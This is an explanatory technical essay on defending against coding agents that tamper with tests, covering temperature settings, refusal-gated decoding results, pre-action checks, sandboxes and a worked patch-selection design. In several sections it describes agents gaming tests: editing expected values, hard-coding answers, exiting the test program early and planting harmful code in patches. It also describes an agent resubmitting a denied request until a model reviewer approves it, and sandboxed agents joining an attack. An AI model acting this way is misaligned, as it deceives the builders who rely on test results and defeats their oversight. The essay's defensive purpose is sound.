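Builders can also set the temperature by the model's uncertainty, which software can measure as the entropy of the next-token distribution. But lowering the temperature whenever entropy is high can make an exploit more likely. In the earlier example with 17 honest options, entropy is high (2.8 nats) because the honest options divide most of the probability among them. Lowering the temperature there makes the exploit more likely, while raising it to 1.5 reduces the exploit's probability from 15% to 11%. A rule triggered by high entropy also wouldn't affect an agent with a 99% chance of editing the test, because that agent's entropy is almost zero.

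Builders can't do any of this with GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules out both token probabilities and custom temperatures. The closest substitute is changing the effort setting partway through a conversation, which OpenAI and Anthropic allow. OpenAI suggests more effort for difficult work and less for routine follow-ups. A builder could raise the effort after a test fails for the third time, but would have to measure whether that made tampering more or less common.

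### Refusal-gated decoding

Refusal-gated decoding, described earlier, changes the temperature within a single response by using greedy decoding for refusals and a high temperature for everything else. It discards the greedy draft before sampling, so an answer that isn't a refusal has exactly the same probabilities as under ordinary sampling. If it kept the draft's opening, every such answer would start the same way.

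The method needs a list of refusal openings for each model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* combined an existing list with a few new openings. It then used a classifier to label each model's answers to a separate set of prompts, and added openings that rarely appeared in non-refusals.

The evaluation covered seven open models and 2,650 prompts, about half of which should be refused, with ten samples per prompt at each of three temperatures. In the worst case at temperature 2, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 84.0% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding when it used ordinary sampling, and 96.1% with the gate.

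The improvement was larger for repeated requests. With ten tries per prompt, the gate cut the share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent answer from 14.5–38% to 1.5–12%. A user who resends a prompt gets the same greedy refusal each time, unless the gate failed to recognise that refusal.

A missed refusal isn't always harmful, because the model may still refuse when the software samples a new answer. The table shows this for three of the models at temperature 2.

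| Model | Greedy refusals the gate missed | Missed cases where the sample wasn't a refusal | Greedy refusals lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 20.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 40.4% | 1.1% |

Most of the missed refusals opened by deflecting or objecting, or used refusal wording that wasn't on the list. Only 4.3% complied at first and declined later.

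The gate adds 2% to 4% to the response time, while writing a complete greedy answer first nearly doubled it for almost the same protection. Two classifiers that screened the prompt were mostly faster than the gate and preserved a similar share of refusals, but they sent many harmless prompts to greedy decoding, including up to 77% of the prompts in one benchmark that the model would have answered. A variant of the gate cut the added time to at most 0.5%. It predicts a refusal from the model's internal activity after the model reads the prompt, and skips the draft when the prediction is confident.

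The gate treats every greedy refusal as worth keeping, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests. It also requires control over decoding, so builders can't add it to a commercial model with a fixed temperature. Tampering is hard to recognise from the start of the output, so the builder of a coding agent is better off checking what a command would change.

### Fixed checks before irreversible actions

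Random proposals do little damage if a fixed rule decides which of them take effect. For example, a short program can list the files that a patch changes and reject any patch that touches the tests. It gives the same result for the same patch, whatever the agent's temperature, but it covers only the cases its programmer thought of.

A model can judge cases that no rule covers. In October 2026, OpenAI added an automatic review to its service for running agents, in which a model approves or denies an agent's requests to use tools, based on the intent of the conversation and the risk. But a model's decisions can vary from one try to the next. If a reviewer wrongly approves a bad request 10% of the time, and each decision is independent, an agent that submits the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through. Builders can avoid this by making a denial final or ending the attempt after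 a few denials.

The check also has to finish before the agent acts. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour while it works and can stop a conversation for review. But this monitoring is asynchronous, meaning the agent doesn't wait for the result, so the monitor may detect a database deletion only after it has happened.

OpenAI suggests instructing the model to finish all preparation before asking for human approval, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result" as the last step before a deployment or merge. The user then reads the patch itself instead of a description of it. In the same suggested prompt, OpenAI tells the model that reversible tasks need no permission, which leaves the model to judge what is reversible. A builder can avoid relying on that judgement by not giving the agent a password for the live system.

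### Exploring in a disposable copy

If an agent works in a disposable copy of a project and deletes files or breaks the build, the builder can throw the copy away. This makes a high temperature or a large number of attempts much less dangerous.

How well the copy contains the agent depends on how the builder makes it. One of OpenAI's suggested prompts mentions isolated worktrees, which are separate working folders for the same project. They stop parallel attempts from overwriting each other's files, but commands still run on the same computer with the same network access. A sandbox also restricts what the commands can reach. OpenAI has offered hosted sandboxes for agents since September 2026, and builders can connect their own.

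Working in a sandboxed copy doesn't make every action reversible. If the agent can reach the internet, it can send real emails from the sandbox. Isolation can also fail, as it did with the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even a working sandbox limits only the effects of commands the agent runs while it works. If the agent hides something harmful in a patch, the patch does its harm once someone runs it outside the sandbox.

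### A design for the February bug

Suppose a builder wants the February bug fixed by a commercial model with a fixed temperature. The following design allows variety in the drafts and keeps it out of everything afterwards:

1. Create five sandboxes, each with a copy of the project but without network access, passwords or the version history.
2. Let the agent read and run the visible tests, but write only to the program's code.
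3. Send five separate requests, each suggesting a different approach. One might ask for a list of possible causes first, and another for a solution that uses a standard date library.
4. Copy each patch into a fresh sandbox, and run the visible tests and then held-out tests for the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2028.
5. Pick at random among the patches that pass everything. If none does, report a failure.
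6. Have a reviewer read the chosen patch, then have a program apply exactly that patch to the real project.

| Part of the design | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Five varied drafts | One unlucky or unimaginative attempt | All five come from one model and may fail alike |
| Sandboxes | Damage to live files during the work | Harmful code in the patch, or a flaw in the sandbox |
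| No write access to tests | Changing the expected 29 to 28 | Hard-coding, or code that interferes with the test program |
| Held-out tests | A hard-coded 29, or a rule for every fourth year | Mistakes that no test covers |
| Random choice among passing patches | A ranking, such as by speed, that favours an exploit | An exploit that passes every test |
| One reviewed change | Suspicious or unrelated edits | The reviewer overlooks something |

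Removing write access to the tests doesn't stop two of the three exploits that Hu and colleagues studied. An agent can still end the test program early or return an object that compares as equal to anything, because both exploits work from inside the agent's own code. The held-out checks should therefore run the function in one process and have a separate process compare the plain number it returns with the right answer.

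Some invented rates show how the protections add up. Suppose every attempt passes the visible test when the agent can edit the tests. Of these attempts, 60% repair the function properly, 20% hard-code the 29, 15% edit the test and 4% treat every fourth year as a leap year. The last 1% repair the function but also add a harmful change that no test covers.

| Protection added | Attempts still accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are unsound |
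|---|---|---|
| Visible test only | 100% | 40% |
| No write access to tests | 85% | 29% |
| Held-out test for 2028 | 65% | 7.7% |
| Held-out test for 1900 | 61% | 1.6% |
| Reviewer who catches four in five harmful changes | 60.2% | 0.3% |

The second row assumes that an agent fails if it can't edit the test. If it hard-codes the answer instead, the unsound share stays at 40% until the test for 2028 lowers it to the same 7.7%. With 61% of attempts passing all the tests, five attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one candidate for review.

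The held-out tests stay useful only if the agent never sees their results. If the builder tells the agent about the failure for 2028 and asks for another try, the agent can hard-code that year too. A builder who ranks patches by a graded score, instead of choosing at random, could use one of the cautious selection rules described earlier to limit the score's influence on the choice.

On a much harder bug, the same design protects the user mostly by returning nothing. Suppose that only 0.01% of attempts are proper repairs and 1% contain a harmful change that passes every test. Five attempts have a 5% chance of producing a candidate, and 99% of candidates are harmful. If a reviewer catches four in five of the harmful ones, 95% of the approved patches are still harmful. A hundred attempts would raise the chance of a candidate to 64% without making the candidates better, so the builder should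 set the limit before the first attempt and keep to it.
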